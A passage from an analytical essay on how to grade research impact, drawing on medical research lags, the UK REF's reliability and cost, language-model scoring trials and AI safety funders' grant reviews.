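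| Smoking bans, from the first evidence on passive smoking | 39 | Research review to national policy (19) |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for schizophrenia | 48 | First research on people to first research review (23) |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for depression | 49 | Discovery to first research on people (15) |
| Tobacco advertising ban, from the first evidence that smoking is harmful | 54 | Research review to national policy (30) |

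All of these took longer than 17 years, partly because they cover the whole history of an intervention. The time also depends heavily on the end point. In the last row, the same early evidence led to a ban on television advertising after 26 years and to a much wider ban after 54.

Some of the time went to a large trial, which researchers needed to learn whether screening for aortic aneurysms did more good than harm. These bulges in the body's main artery can burst and kill, but screening also finds some that would never have burst, and the surgery to repair them is risky. Because this work was necessary, Hanney and colleagues recommend calling the total "time elapsed" and keeping "time lag" for avoidable delays.

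Only the first two cases in the table could fit within the REF's dates, the second by a few months. REF 2029 accepts research from 2008 onwards and impacts up to July 2028, so the longest lag it can credit is about 20 and a half years. A 17-year lag qualifies only if the impact comes in 2025 or later. A university that ran a later trial could still get credit for something like aneurysm screening, but the university that had the original idea would not. The dates are less of a problem for AI safety because most of the research is recent.

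Lags can also be very short. In *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, Hanney, Wooding and colleagues (2020) described four ways to save time so that a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years: spending more, running stages in parallel, accepting more risk and speeding up procedures such as ethics review. The UK began vaccinating people in December 2020, 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

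But the Oxford team had been working on a vaccine against a related coronavirus since well before 2020, and an international coalition founded in 2017 had paid for work on vaccines against an unknown future "Disease X". An assessor grading a Disease X grant in 2019 would have found few benefits outside academia, but in 2021 might have called it one of the best grants in medicine. AI safety donors also pay for preparations that may look useless until there is an emergency, so the date of the assessment could affect the grade as much as the quality of the work does.

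### Do early signs predict later impact?

Since the final effects take so long, a funder wants to know which early features of a grant predict them. *Understanding factors associated with the translation of cardiovascular research* describes Project Retrosight, in which researchers scored 29 heart and stroke grants in Australia, Canada and the UK to look for such features. The study began with 1,347 project grants that funders had awarded between 1989 and 1993, which left 15 to 20 years for effects to appear.

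The evaluators asked the lead researchers about the results of their grants. They then sorted the grants by country, size, type of research (laboratory or clinical) and a rough estimate of impact, and drew a random sample from each group. Nine of the 28 researchers they first picked declined or didn't complete a case study, and those with few results to report may have been more likely to drop out.

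All 14 clinical grants had some impact outside academia, compared with nine of the 15 laboratory grants. On the panel's scale of 0 to 9, clinical research averaged 4.9 for informing policy and 4.0 for health, while laboratory research averaged 2.5 and 1.9. The evaluators note that laboratory research usually takes longer to reach patients, so a later assessment might have found a smaller gap.

Scientific success was a poor guide to wider benefits. Across the 29 grants, ratings for knowledge had a correlation of 0.13 with ratings for policy, 0.12 with ratings for health and −0.05 with ratings for the economy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few grants, the evaluators could have missed a moderate relationship, but these results don't support treating early citations as a sign of later health benefits.

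Planning looked more promising. The evaluators checked whether each clinical team had thought through how its findings might reach patients. The teams behind all five clinical grants with the most impact outside academia had done this, compared with one of the four with the least. If planning made no difference, a split this strongly in its favour would have about a 1 in 21 chance of occurring. The same five teams had contact with practitioners and patients, as did two of the bottom four, a split with a 1 in 6 chance of occurring by luck. The evaluators looked at many factors, so they could expect a few such patterns by chance.

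Hindsight is a more serious problem, because the evaluators searched for common factors in grants they already knew had done well or badly. Some of their evidence of planning also came from what researchers said, many years later, about why they had applied. A scientist whose work ended up in a guideline may well remember intending that. To test whether planning predicts impact, a funder could ask people who don't know the outcomes to score the original applications, then compare those scores with what happened.

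One grant had effects quite quickly. It paid for an evaluation of a scheme to put defibrillators in all of Scotland's ambulances, and guidelines drew on the results from 1992 onwards. The ambulance service was closely involved throughout, and the lead researcher chaired its professional advisory group, so people who could use the findings already knew about them.

### What a delay does to the return

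British economists have estimated the value of medical research benefits, allowing for the delay before they appear. Their first report, *Medical Research: What's it Worth?* (2008), covered heart disease and mental health. *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research* (Glover, Buxton and colleagues, 2014) then applied the method to cancer.

They estimated that the UK government and charities spent £15 billion on cancer research between 1970 and 2009, in 2011/12 prices. They also estimated that less smoking, three screening programmes and the main treatments for three cancers produced a health gain of 5.9 million QALYs from 1991 to 2010. At £25,000 each, these were worth about £148 billion, or £124 billion after subtracting what the National Health Service spent to deliver them.

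The economists looked at the papers cited in 22 clinical guidelines and credited UK research with 17% of that benefit, or about £21 billion, based on where the papers' authors worked. They assumed a lag of 15 years between spending and benefits, based partly on the age of the cited papers, so they compared the benefits from 1991 to 2010 with spending from 1976 to 1995. They found a return of 10% a year, meaning that the benefits were as large as if the research money had been invested at 10% interest.

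The 2008 report estimated returns of 9% for heart disease research and, with less confidence, 7% for mental health research. *Estimating the returns to United Kingdom publicly funded musculoskeletal disease research* (Glover, Montague and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to diseases of the muscles, bones and joints, for which *Transforming the practice of medicine through team science* gives a return of 7%. These figures cover only health benefits. The 2008 report added 30% for benefits to the wider economy, but that estimate came largely from American studies of research in various fields.

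The similar results are only partly reassuring because the same group used much the same method each time. Raftery and colleagues warn that such high returns depend heavily on assumptions about how much of a health gain is due to research. Reduced smoking, for example, accounts for 51% of the QALYs in the cancer study. Glover and colleagues counted the effects of tobacco taxes and laws as benefits of research because the evidence had made those measures possible. It is reasonable to claim that research contributed, but politicians and campaigners could claim the same QALYs.

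Assumptions about the lag between research and health gains vary even more. A 2003 Australian study compared research spending with health gains in the same year, effectively assuming no lag. Its 2008 edition assumed a lag of 40 years.

A simplified calculation shows why the lag matters. Suppose each pound spent on research produces nothing for L years and then yields a benefit of b pounds every year for ever. At an interest rate of r, that stream of benefits is worth b/r when the lag ends. Its value today is smaller, because the funder has to wait, so it is divided by (1 + r) once for each year of the lag. The return is the interest rate at which the value today equals the pound spent:

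b = r(1 + r)^L

If b is 30p, the return depends on the lag as follows. The last column gives Morris and colleagues' estimates for heart disease, which come from a more detailed calculation.

| Lag | Return if each £1 yields 30p a year | Published estimate for heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 18% | – |
| 10 years | 11% | 13% |
| 17 years | 8% | 9% |
| 25 years | 6% | 6% |

Doubling the annual benefit to 60p while keeping the lag at 17 years would raise the return from 8% to about 11%. Cutting the lag to 10 years instead would have roughly the same effect. A funder who compares grants only by the size of their eventual benefits could therefore rank them wrongly.

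### Will the benefit arrive in time?

A medical advance that arrives late is worth less, but it still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards. A method for preventing an AI catastrophe helps only if it is in use before the catastrophe would happen. Nobody knows when that might be, so forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive are a rough guide to the time available.

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive differ widely. In July 2026, the list of AGI questions on the forecasting website Metaculus showed August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for the first general one. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median of 2050 from its expert panel. That figure assumes AGI arrives before 2100 and uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform nearly all professionals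 at mostly non-physical work. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute said recent test results suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Suppose that research takes L years to come into use, and that the event it is meant to influence has a chance p of happening each year. The chance that the research is in use before the event is (1 − p)^L. If p is 10%, the event is as likely as not to happen within seven years, slightly later than the Metaculus date for general AI. If p is 3%, it is as likely as not to happen within about 23 years, close to the experts' median.

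| Time until the research is in use | Chance it is in time if p is 10% | Chance it is in time if p is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 73% | 91% |
| 10 years | 35% | 74% |
| 17 years | 17% | 60% |

On the earlier forecast, research that takes 3 years is more than four times as likely to be in time as research that takes 17, but on the later forecast it is only about one and a half times as likely. Two graders who agree about everything a slow project has achieved could therefore still disagree about its value, because they expect advanced AI at different times. The calculation is crude, since the risk may rise from year to year and some research would still be useful after AGI arrives.

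A grade also has to come early enough to inform later grants. A medical charity that learned in 2010 which of its 1990 grants had worked could use the lesson for decades, but an AI safety funder that waits 17 years may have no important decisions left to make. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more to AI safety in 2026 than in the previous two years combined, so most of its recent grants have had less than three years to take effect.

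Lags in AI safety seem shorter. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and Open Philanthropy recommended it in a report on AI risk the next year. OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 about a year after the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, although it is unclear how much the report influenced the decision. In June 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. OpenAI used a version of it to train ChatGPT, which it released more than five years later, in November 2022.

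AI companies don't need a regulator's approval or ten years of trials to change how they train a model, so it makes sense that they can adopt research faster than hospitals. But these examples were easy to find because the research had a visible effect, and the medical averages have the same bias. A changed funding priority, a delayed release and a new training method also only reach the policy and adoption stages of the Payback Framework. Medical research can also reach a guideline within a few years, and the 17-year figure is meant to cover more of the process. None of the three examples shows whether the research made a catastrophe less likely, or how long that takes. Christiano's method also made language models much more useful to customers, which may have sped up the development of more dangerous ones.

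### Measuring harm that did not happen

Randomized trials give medicine a good way to measure prevented harm. Suppose researchers offer aneurysm screening to a randomly chosen half of 20,000 older men. Over ten years, 20 men in that half die of a burst aneurysm, compared with 40 in the other half. Screening has prevented about 20 deaths, although nobody can say which men it saved. The method requires two groups that were alike at the start and enough deaths to show a difference.

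When there has been no trial, evaluators often compare a population with itself at an earlier date. Glover and colleagues estimated that between 1990 and 2008 new cases of lung cancer in the UK fell by about 6,500 a year, and of cervical cancer by about 1,400. They relied on other studies to link the fall in lung cancer to less smoking and the fall in cervical cancer to screening. Such a comparison is weaker evidence than a trial because other things change over 18 years. The 40% fall in hospital infections that Raftery and colleagues report has the same weakness.

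When a catastrophe has never happened, evaluators have no earlier rate or second group to compare against, and waiting doesn't help much. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, and one extraordinarily successful grant cuts it to 0.9%. Ten years without a catastrophe would then be 91.4% likely with the grant and 90.4% likely without it. A funder would learn almost nothing from ten safe years about whether the grant worked, even though the reduction in risk could be very valuable.

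Evaluators therefore have to use an earlier event as a stand-in, as the cancer economists did with smoking. A model based on past deaths already showed how many years a non-smoker could expect to gain. Once the economists knew how many fewer people smoked, they could estimate the benefit without waiting for people who had never smoked to live out their lives.

In AI safety, the closest equivalent to a medical trial is a test of dangerous behaviour. A company can give a model the same tasks thousands of times, with and without a new safety method, and count how often it does something harmful. The two rates are directly comparable, although the model may behave differently outside the test. Evaluators who also count real-world incidents should measure them relative to how much people use AI agents, because growing use could otherwise hide an improvement. Incidents that companies don't report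 would still be missing.

An evaluator could also use other proxies that are less directly related to harm, such as how many companies run a certain test before releasing a model, whether a failed test has ever stopped a release, or how quickly staff can shut down a misbehaving system in a drill. These are worth recording because they can change during a grant, but they only show that people are doing something differently, which may not make anyone safer.

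Morris and colleagues report that doctors gave lidocaine to heart attack patients as a preventive treatment for 25 years without evidence that it was effective. A funder who graded by adoption would have counted the research behind it as a success. Trials can eventually expose such a mistake in medicine because heart attacks are common, but no trial could do so for an AI safety measure that companies adopt to prevent a single catastrophe. If a grant cuts failures in a test from 10% to 2%, the funder can record that as a result. The funder should separately write down its judgement of how much this reduces the chance of catastrophe, with reasons, so that others can challenge it.

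## How reliable and how costly are impact grades?

Two assessors who agree on what a grant achieved may still give it different grades. A grade is reliable if a second group of assessors would reach the same one from the same evidence. A reliable grade can still be wrong, since both groups could make the same mistake. But if the second group would often reach a different grade, a funder shouldn't put much weight on the first group's grade.

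### Do assessors agree?

The simplest test of reliability is to have two panels grade the same cases separately. Outsiders can't check the REF's grades this way because the REF destroyed the grades of individual cases as a matter of policy, according to *Assessing the societal influence of academic research with ChatGPT* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2024). Most of the evidence on agreement is therefore indirect.

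Samuel and Derrick (2015), in *Societal impact evaluation*, interviewed 62 evaluators from the health panels before REF 2014 began and found that they had different views of what impact was. During the REF 2014 pilot assessment of medical cases, some panel members thought that only an internationally applicable benefit should get the highest score, and others disagreed. Some also expected trouble with preventive medicine, the part of medicine that most resembles AI safety.

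Universities sometimes submit the same journal article to the REF more than once, which allows a rough comparison with impact grades. One estimate for interdisciplinary articles is that assessors agreed on the star level 70% of the time when they were in the same subject and 53% when they were in different subjects. These figures depend on untested assumptions about how often panels checked each other's scores. Agreement on impact may well be lower, because academics have much more practice at judging papers than impact.

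A Payback panel could measure agreement because each member rates every grant numerically, but the panel's average hides the differences. Suppose nine members rate grants from 0 to 9, and their ratings of a grant typically differ from the average by 1.5 points. The average then has a typical error of 1.5/√9 = 0.5 points, and the gap between two grants' averages has a typical error of about 0.7. About one in six pairs of equally good grants would be at least a point apart by chance.

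A larger panel reduces this kind of error but not mistakes that all members share. The nine people who rated the heart and stroke grants worked from the same tables, so an error in a table could have misled all of them. The Thai scores for drug evaluations don't show how often two people would have agreed, because the second researcher checked the first one's scores instead of scoring the evaluations independently.

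### How panels settle on a grade

REF panel members discuss cases before grading them. Gemma Derrick, who studies research evaluation, interviewed REF 2014 panellists and observed panels. *Writing impact case studies* (Reichard, Reed and colleagues, 2020) summarises her conclusion that scores depended strongly on who the assessors were and how they worked together. Panellists had little experience of judging impact, and many fell back on signs of scientific excellence, which they knew how to judge. Derrick compared the resulting shortcuts to "groupthink".

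Such shortcuts can make panels agree more without making them more accurate. For example, a panel might be unsure how to value a change in public attitudes until a respected member suggests that publication in a famous journal is a good sign. If the others adopt this rule, they will agree more often, but their grades will partly reflect the journal's reputation instead of the change in attitudes.

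Panels also practised on sample cases, which helped them agree quickly on an unfamiliar criterion but left them less time to argue about what they valued. Later, the main panels examined the provisional scores of the subject panels below them. According to Watermeyer (2020), this gave panellists more confidence in the final scores but also came across as surveillance. A subject panel that wants its scores to resemble other panels' may pay less attention to the merits of its cases.

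*Assessing impact submissions for REF2014* (Manville, Guthrie and colleagues, 2015) evaluated the assessment process for the funding bodies. According to Chemistry World's *Report claims wider impact of academic work was fairly determined*, a large majority of the panellists surveyed for the evaluation felt they had assessed impact in a "fair, reliable and robust way". This is weak evidence of reliability, because panellists know whether their own group agreed but not whether another group would have given the same grades. Recording each member's score before the discussion and giving some of the cases to a second panel would be more informative.

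### Errors that all assessors share

Two panels could agree perfectly and both be wrong because they saw the same unrepresentative or slanted evidence. Departments submit their best cases to the REF. In an Australian study summarised by Greenhalgh and colleagues, evaluators instead wrote up 50 health studies, including those that had changed nothing, and an expert panel scored them on criteria taken from the REF. Only 19 had affected policy or practice, whereas 87% of the impact work submitted to REF 2021 got at least three stars. The two results measure different things, but departments' selection of their best cases probably explains much of the gap.

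Selection also favours cases that people have overrated. Suppose a university asks its staff to rate 20 possible cases and submits the top five. Some of the five will make the list because they had the most impact, and others because the staff rated them too generously. The less accurate the ratings, the more overrated cases the university will submit.

The department then writes its own account, often with little evidence. Kousha and Thelwall cite a survey after REF 2014 in which 68% of respondents reported difficulty providing evidence of impact. Reichard and colleagues found some poor attempts to make up for a lack of evidence. One department claimed credit for a large company's product because it resembled a prototype its researchers had built. Another claimed worldwide economic benefits worth billions of pounds, citing an unpublished report by its own team that didn't disclose the method.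 Both cases got low grades, so panels can catch claims that look weak on paper, but they are less likely to catch a false claim that looks convincing.

Testimonials often come from people or organisations with ties to the research or the researchers. Among the low-scoring cases, Reichard and colleagues found statements from organisations that had commissioned the research, a publisher praising its own book and the department's own staff. Oxford's 2021 case likewise relied on an email from a foundation that had funded the research. A panel can allow for these ties if it knows about them, but it may not know that an apparently independent official used to work with the researchers.

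Even honest witnesses can give a misleading picture. If a department writes to ten officials and two reply warmly, it can quote only those two. Officials who ignored the research have little reason to reply. The problem could be worse in AI safety, where many potential witnesses depend on the same few donors or have worked with one another.

Case studies are also hard to compare. Bornmann, Haunschild and Adams (2018) point out in *Do altmetrics assess societal impact in a comparable way to case studies?* that each one is unique and that its results don't generalise to the whole institution. A panel that rates a new cancer test above a new museum exhibition may be judging the evidence, or it may just prefer health to culture.

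### Good writing or good impact?

Critics of the REF suspect that panels reward good writing. Reichard and colleagues compared strong and weak cases from REF 2014. They inferred individual grades mainly from departments whose cases had all received the same grade. This gave them 124 cases with four stars and 93 with one or two, together less than 3% of cases submitted. They used software to compare the language of these cases, and six people read a partly overlapping set of 85 high-scoring and 90 low-scoring cases. The last row of this table comes from the software and the rest from the readers.

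| Feature | High-scoring cases | Low-scoring cases |
|---|---|---|
| Said who benefited, with evidence of reach and significance | 84% | 32% |
| Clearly linked the research to the impact | 97% | 50% |
| Had generally high-quality supporting evidence | 82% | 7% |
| Used adjectives inappropriately to describe the impact | 20% | 38% |
| Reading ease (a higher score means easier to read) | 30.9 | 27.5 |

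High-scoring cases were more likely to include phrases such as "cited in" and "resulting in", and their descriptions of causes and effects were more explicit. Low-scoring cases contained more text about how researchers had publicised their work, with mentions of events and "dissemination" but no explanation of what changed as a result.

We can't tell from these differences whether the panels rewarded writing or impact, because strong impact is easier to write about well. A department whose research reduced infections in 40 hospitals can name the hospitals and give the figures. If the research changed nothing, even an excellent writer would struggle to be specific about its impact. Money could also improve both the writing and the impact, since a university that can afford professional writers may also be able to afford staff who help researchers reach policymakers.

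The readers also seem to have known the scores, because their list of questions included what might account for each case's high or low score. Knowing that a case got four stars may have made them think better of its evidence. The software didn't have this problem, and the difference it measured in reading ease was much smaller.

Bella Reichard, the study's lead author, later argued that style probably had little influence. In *Rhetoric over substance?* (2024), she checked the summaries of 76 cases for 47 features of evaluative language and found measurable differences in only five. Six of eight measures of how well the text held together also showed no significant difference. This makes it less likely that panels mostly graded the writing, but counting features can't rule out an effect, because one memorable sentence might sway a panel. Researchers could separate the effect of style from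 that of the impact itself by writing up the same impact in two styles and randomly assigning the versions to different assessors.

### What the grades cost

Much of the cost of the REF is university staff time. In *Preparing impact submissions for REF 2014*, a report for the funding bodies, Manville, Morgan Jones and colleagues (2015) estimated that universities spent about £55 million preparing their impact submissions, or about £8,000 for each of the almost 7,000 case studies. These figures include the statement each department wrote about how it supported impact, but not the panels' time.

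The University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector* puts the total cost of REF 2021 at around £471 million. That figure covers the assessment of papers and the research environment as well as impact. If impact accounted for a quarter of the cost, in line with its weight in the results, each of the 6,781 impact case studies cost about £17,000. This is a rough estimate because writing a case study may take more or less work than that weight suggests.

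If the 2021 results help distribute £2 billion a year for seven years, the assessment cost only a little over 3% of that money, but the workload is still one of the main complaints about the REF. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Has generative AI already transformed research assessment* quotes Richard Watermeyer, a professor of higher education at Bristol, on the demands the REF makes on universities and on more than 700 reviewers.

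Based on Manifund's totals, Coefficient Giving's 232 AI safety grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 115 in 2026 averaged about $550,000. The totals don't show the medians, which are probably lower because a few very large grants can raise an average a lot. This table compares these average grants, and a hypothetical $50,000 grant to one researcher, with the two costs per case, converted at about $1.30 to the pound.

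| Size of grant | Grading cost at £8,000 per case | Grading cost at £17,000 per case |
|---|---|---|
| $1.8 million | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| $550,000 | 2% | 4% |
| $50,000 | 21% | 44% |

A REF-style case study would therefore add little to the cost of a large grant, but for a small one it could use up money that would have paid for months of research. It would also be the grantee's own account, and an evaluator who interviews people and looks for effects the grantee missed might well need more time. Greenhalgh and colleagues conclude that the most robust methods of assessing impact take a lot of labour and aren't always affordable.

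### Language models as assessors and writers

Language models might make grading cheaper. Kousha and Thelwall gave ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the REF's guidelines and asked it to score 6,220 public case studies from REF 2021. The grades of individual cases no longer exist, so they compared the model's scores with the average impact score of each case's department.

The model's grades were far too high. When it received entire case studies, it gave 99% of them four stars on all five attempts, whereas the REF average was 3.24. It did better when it received only the title and summary, had stricter instructions, and had its scores averaged over 30 attempts. Those scores correlated with the departmental averages at between 0.18 in economics and 0.56 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience. When Kousha and Thelwall averaged the model's scores for each department, the highest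 correlation in any subject was 0.71.

The figures for single cases probably understate how well the model did, because the departmental average is only a rough guide to a case's grade. But the model did best without seeing most of the evidence, which is a bad sign. Kousha and Thelwall describe its scores as "an intelligent guess" and don't recommend replacing experts with the model. They suggest using such scores to cross-check experts' grades or help universities review drafts.

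The model also scored some subjects higher than others, averaging 3.98 stars for clinical medicine and 3.35 for music, drama and other performing arts. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in how much the work matters, but a funder that used the scores to compare subjects would be relying on the model to judge those differences. Some of the reasons it gave were also poor, such as sometimes marking a case down for having only national effects, although an impact doesn't need to be international to have wide reach.

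Newer models would probably do better, as Kousha and Thelwall expected. But a model that sees only the department's account can't tell whether it's true, any more than a human panel can. To find that out, somebody has to check the sources and talk to people the department didn't choose.

Universities are also using AI to prepare their submissions. Earney says in *Generative AI and the REF* that most of this is happening quietly. The University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* lets staff use AI to help edit REF material but not to decide what to submit. In 2026 Times Higher Education quoted a professor who feared that AI would polish universities' statements on their research environment until panels couldn't tell them apart. Impact cases are also narratives written to a template, so the same concern may apply to them.

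If AI improves everyone's writing, the REF could become fairer to universities that can't afford professional writers. But vague writing can be a sign that a department has little to report, and AI could remove that sign without adding any evidence. An audit might not solve this. Simon Green, a pro vice-chancellor at the University of Salford, told the magazine that misrepresentation in such statements would be hard to prove unless the audit found a very technical breach.

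The final guidance for REF 2029 bans panel members from uploading submissions to AI tools or using AI to generate judgements of quality. Salmon (2026), in *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?*, reports that Watermeyer and James Wilsdon, who heads an institute that studies research, expect the ban to become harder to sustain. However, *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports that the vast majority of academics don't want AI to assess the REF.

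In December 2026, Research England's Catriona Firth said that the REF was "not the place to experiment" with AI because so much money depends on it (Times Higher Education, *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment*, 2026). She said that the funders would test any radical change before using it in a later round. The article adds that she saw people's perceptions as a bigger obstacle than the ability of the latest models.

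UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, plans to run AI on past grant applications and compare the AI's conclusions with the decisions UKRI made. This could show whether AI would have made similar choices more cheaply, but not whether either set of choices was good. If the AI and the reviewers disagreed about an application that UKRI funded, the grant's later results might help show which was right. Rejected applications would be harder to check, because many of those projects may never have gone ahead.

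### Does grading change the research?

Governments grade research impact partly to encourage more of it. Critics worry that grading will also change which topics researchers choose. Reichard and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers feared that the pursuit of impact was distorting priorities, for example by discouraging curiosity-driven work. In one of these studies, university managers said there wasn't enough evidence that the REF was pushing research in either direction.

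There is better evidence that the REF changed what universities submitted. In 2014 a department needed roughly one case study for every ten staff it entered, plus one. A member of that year's education panel wrote in Social Science Space's *Higher Education Reform* that some departments entered fewer staff to avoid finding another case. In his experience, very few entered more staff to submit an extra one. A department could change how many staff it entered without changing its research, so the grades may have affected submissions more than research.

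Defenders of the REF say it raises the standing of applied research and encourages academics to work with people outside universities. Reichard and colleagues report that researchers and managers in the study about priorities broadly valued the focus on change outside academia. Christopher Smith, the government's choice to lead Research England, told MPs that the REF was an "inbuilt" test of whether public money was producing excellent research, according to Times Higher Education. But Watermeyer has called for civil disobedience against the impact agenda.

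Much of the evidence on both sides is what researchers and managers say about the REF, and they may not know what they would have done without it. Someone who moved from theory to policy work after 2014 might have moved anyway, because a grant became available or a government asked for help. Comparing similar researchers who faced different rules would be more convincing, but the REF covers every UK university at once.

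A donor's grades could affect behaviour more than the REF does. A REF case influences part of a department's funding, while a small AI safety group may depend on one donor for most of its income. If the group expects a poor grade to end that support, it has good reason to choose projects with effects that are quick and easy to document. It might pass up helping a company fix a problem in confidence and write a public report that officials are likely to cite, even if the confidential work would do more to make AI safe.

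## How do AI safety funders judge past grants now?

AI safety funders rarely grade finished grants, so their grades have had little chance to distort research. None of the funders described here appears to use the Payback Framework or anything like a REF panel. They put most of their effort into choosing grants, and they tend to look back at a grant only when the grantee asks for more money.

### What Coefficient Giving publishes

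Coefficient Giving, the largest of these funders, spent much of 2026 trying to make decisions faster. In its update on AI and biosecurity, it says it has shortened its investigations and that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an AI safety institute.

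The update doesn't mention any system for grading grants after they end, but some of the renewals it reports imply a favourable view of past work. For example, Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, got $68 million over three years, more than double what it had received over the previous four. Outsiders can't tell how much that decision depended on Epoch's past results and how much on its plans.

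Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists the funder's biggest successes from a decade of grants. The successes it claims fall at different stages of the Payback model, depending on the cause area.

| Cause | Claimed success | Payback stage |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | Over 100,000 lives saved | 6, final outcome |
| Farm animals | Better lives for over 3 billion animals, largely through company commitments | 6, final outcome |
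| Housing | New policies in New York and California that allow more homes | 4, policies and products |
| AI safety | Early support for people who went on to do "field-defining work" | 3, primary outputs |

The same funder can estimate how many lives its health grants saved, but its claims about AI safety cover only the researchers and their work. A reader of the list can't tell whether the AI safety grants have done as much good as the others.

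The list also leaves out failures. Its main AI safety example is a 2019 grant of $250,000 to a student side project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 fellows each. To judge whether the early grantmaking was good, a reader would also need to know how many similar grants achieved little.

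### The argument for hits-based giving

Many AI safety funders expect most of their grants to achieve little. They call their approach hits-based giving, in which a few very large successes make up for the rest. EA Funds, which is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, expects most of the new fund's grants to "yield no or modest returns".

Suppose a funder can support ten reliable projects that each produce a benefit of 2, or ten long shots that each have a one in ten chance of producing 50. The reliable projects produce 20 in total. The long shots produce 50 on average, but all ten fail 35% of the time. A funder who cares about the total should choose the long shots and shouldn't be alarmed by a bad year.

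The same reasoning can excuse almost any record. If each successful long shot were worth 15 instead of 50, the ten would produce only 15 on average, less than the reliable projects, but the funder would see just as many failures. The funder therefore can't tell a good portfolio of long shots from a bad one by counting successes. It has to estimate how much the successes were worth, and ideally it should write down beforehand what a success would look like and how often it expects one.

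Hits-based giving also makes small samples nearly useless. If one grant in 50 is a hit, a review of 23 grants has a 63% chance of including no hits. When one or two grants account for most of a portfolio's value, a mistake about how much credit they deserve matters more than all the other grades combined. If someone else would have given that student project its first $250,000, Coefficient Giving's best AI safety example becomes much weaker.

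### The Long-Term Future Fund's scores and write-ups

The Long-Term Future Fund left a fuller public record than most funders. One of its managers would investigate an application and score it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add scores. The fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold, which was usually between 2.0 and 2.5 but rose to 2.9 when money was short. In the round described in the fund's *May 2021* (2021), four of the six managers gave the maximum score to a $35,000 grant for John Wentworth's independent research on alignment.

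These scores are forecasts, and the fund could have tested them. When it raised its threshold at the end of 2022, it calculated that the new threshold would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. If those grants turned out no worse than the rest, the scores were of little use for choosing grants.

The managers sometimes did rough calculations as well. In 2023 one of them guessed that they did so explicitly for 5–20% of grants. In 2021 another manager, Adam Gleave, estimated that topping up a doctoral student's income by $20,000 a year would free the student to do 2 to 8 more hours of productive work a week, at a cost of $50 to $200 an hour. For a typical junior AI safety researcher, he would be very keen to pay $50 an hour, mildly in favour at $100 and inclined to refuse at $200, but he might go four times higher or lower depending on the person.

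A later evaluator can check calculations like this. The grant was a renewal, so the fund could ask the student how his working hours had changed after the first grant.

Zhang, Parikh and colleagues published the fund's report on the grants it made between May 2023 and March 2024. A few of the report's write-ups end with a short note on outcomes. A $1,500 grant for computing paid for experiments behind a published paper and benchmark. The paper found that models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks don't naturally follow them on hard ones. A master's student who received $40,680 produced several publications and got into four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to. He also graduated early and didn't need all the money.

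Another write-up, by Linchuan Zhang, shows how hard it can be to judge a grant by more than its outputs. The fund had supported independent researchers working on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The AI company Anthropic published similar work around the same time. Zhang thought the two together were among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who read a draft strongly disagreed about the independent work and argued that only Anthropic's had provided enough evidence for others to build on. Zhang found this plausible but lacked the technical expertise to settle the question.

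The grade depends heavily on this disagreement. If Anthropic's paper would have had the same effect by itself, the grants deserve little counterfactual credit for the advance, however good the research was. The grants may still have helped by training people, since Zhang believed Anthropic later hired some of the researchers.

The fund's managers also discuss possible harm openly in the write-ups. The fund paid $40,000 to turn research on steering language models into an academic paper, and its managers worried that better steering could make models more profitable and speed up the development of more powerful ones. Zhang guessed that they had made the right decision. If the grant did more harm than good, a grade that starts at zero couldn't show it.

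### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's valuations

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's "S-process", a group of recommenders estimates the value of each extra dollar to an applicant. Each recommender draws these estimates as a curve, because the first $100,000 usually does more good than the fifth. They discuss the applicants and revise their curves, and software turns the curves into proposed grants. The donors decide how much weight to give each recommender and can adjust the final amounts.

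For example, a recommender with $400,000 to allocate might value the first $200,000 for group A at 10 points per dollar, anything more for A at 4, and up to $300,000 for group B at 6. Group A would get the first $200,000 and group B the rest. If a second recommender considers B worthless, B's final grant depends on how much the donors trust each recommender.

All of this happens before the grantees spend the money. The fund could later ask people who hadn't taken part to judge the results, then give more weight to the recommenders whose valuations came closest to those judgments. It doesn't appear to publish any such comparison. Manifund reports that a new funder, Lightcone Commons, is using the same process and aims to run four rounds a year, which would more quickly produce valuations to check.

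### Sempere's review of 23 grants

The clearest retrospective came from outside the funds. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked at what became of the grants the Long-Term Future Fund made in November 2018 and April 2019. The April round was by far the larger. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), the fund paid $875,150 to 21 grantees, whom its managers chose through independent voting and discussion.

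The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Nuño Sempere searched briefly for each one on Google and on two online forums where people in the field publish work. He mostly avoided contacting anyone, partly to keep costs down and partly to see how much an outsider could learn. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest and sorted the other 23 into these categories.

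| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
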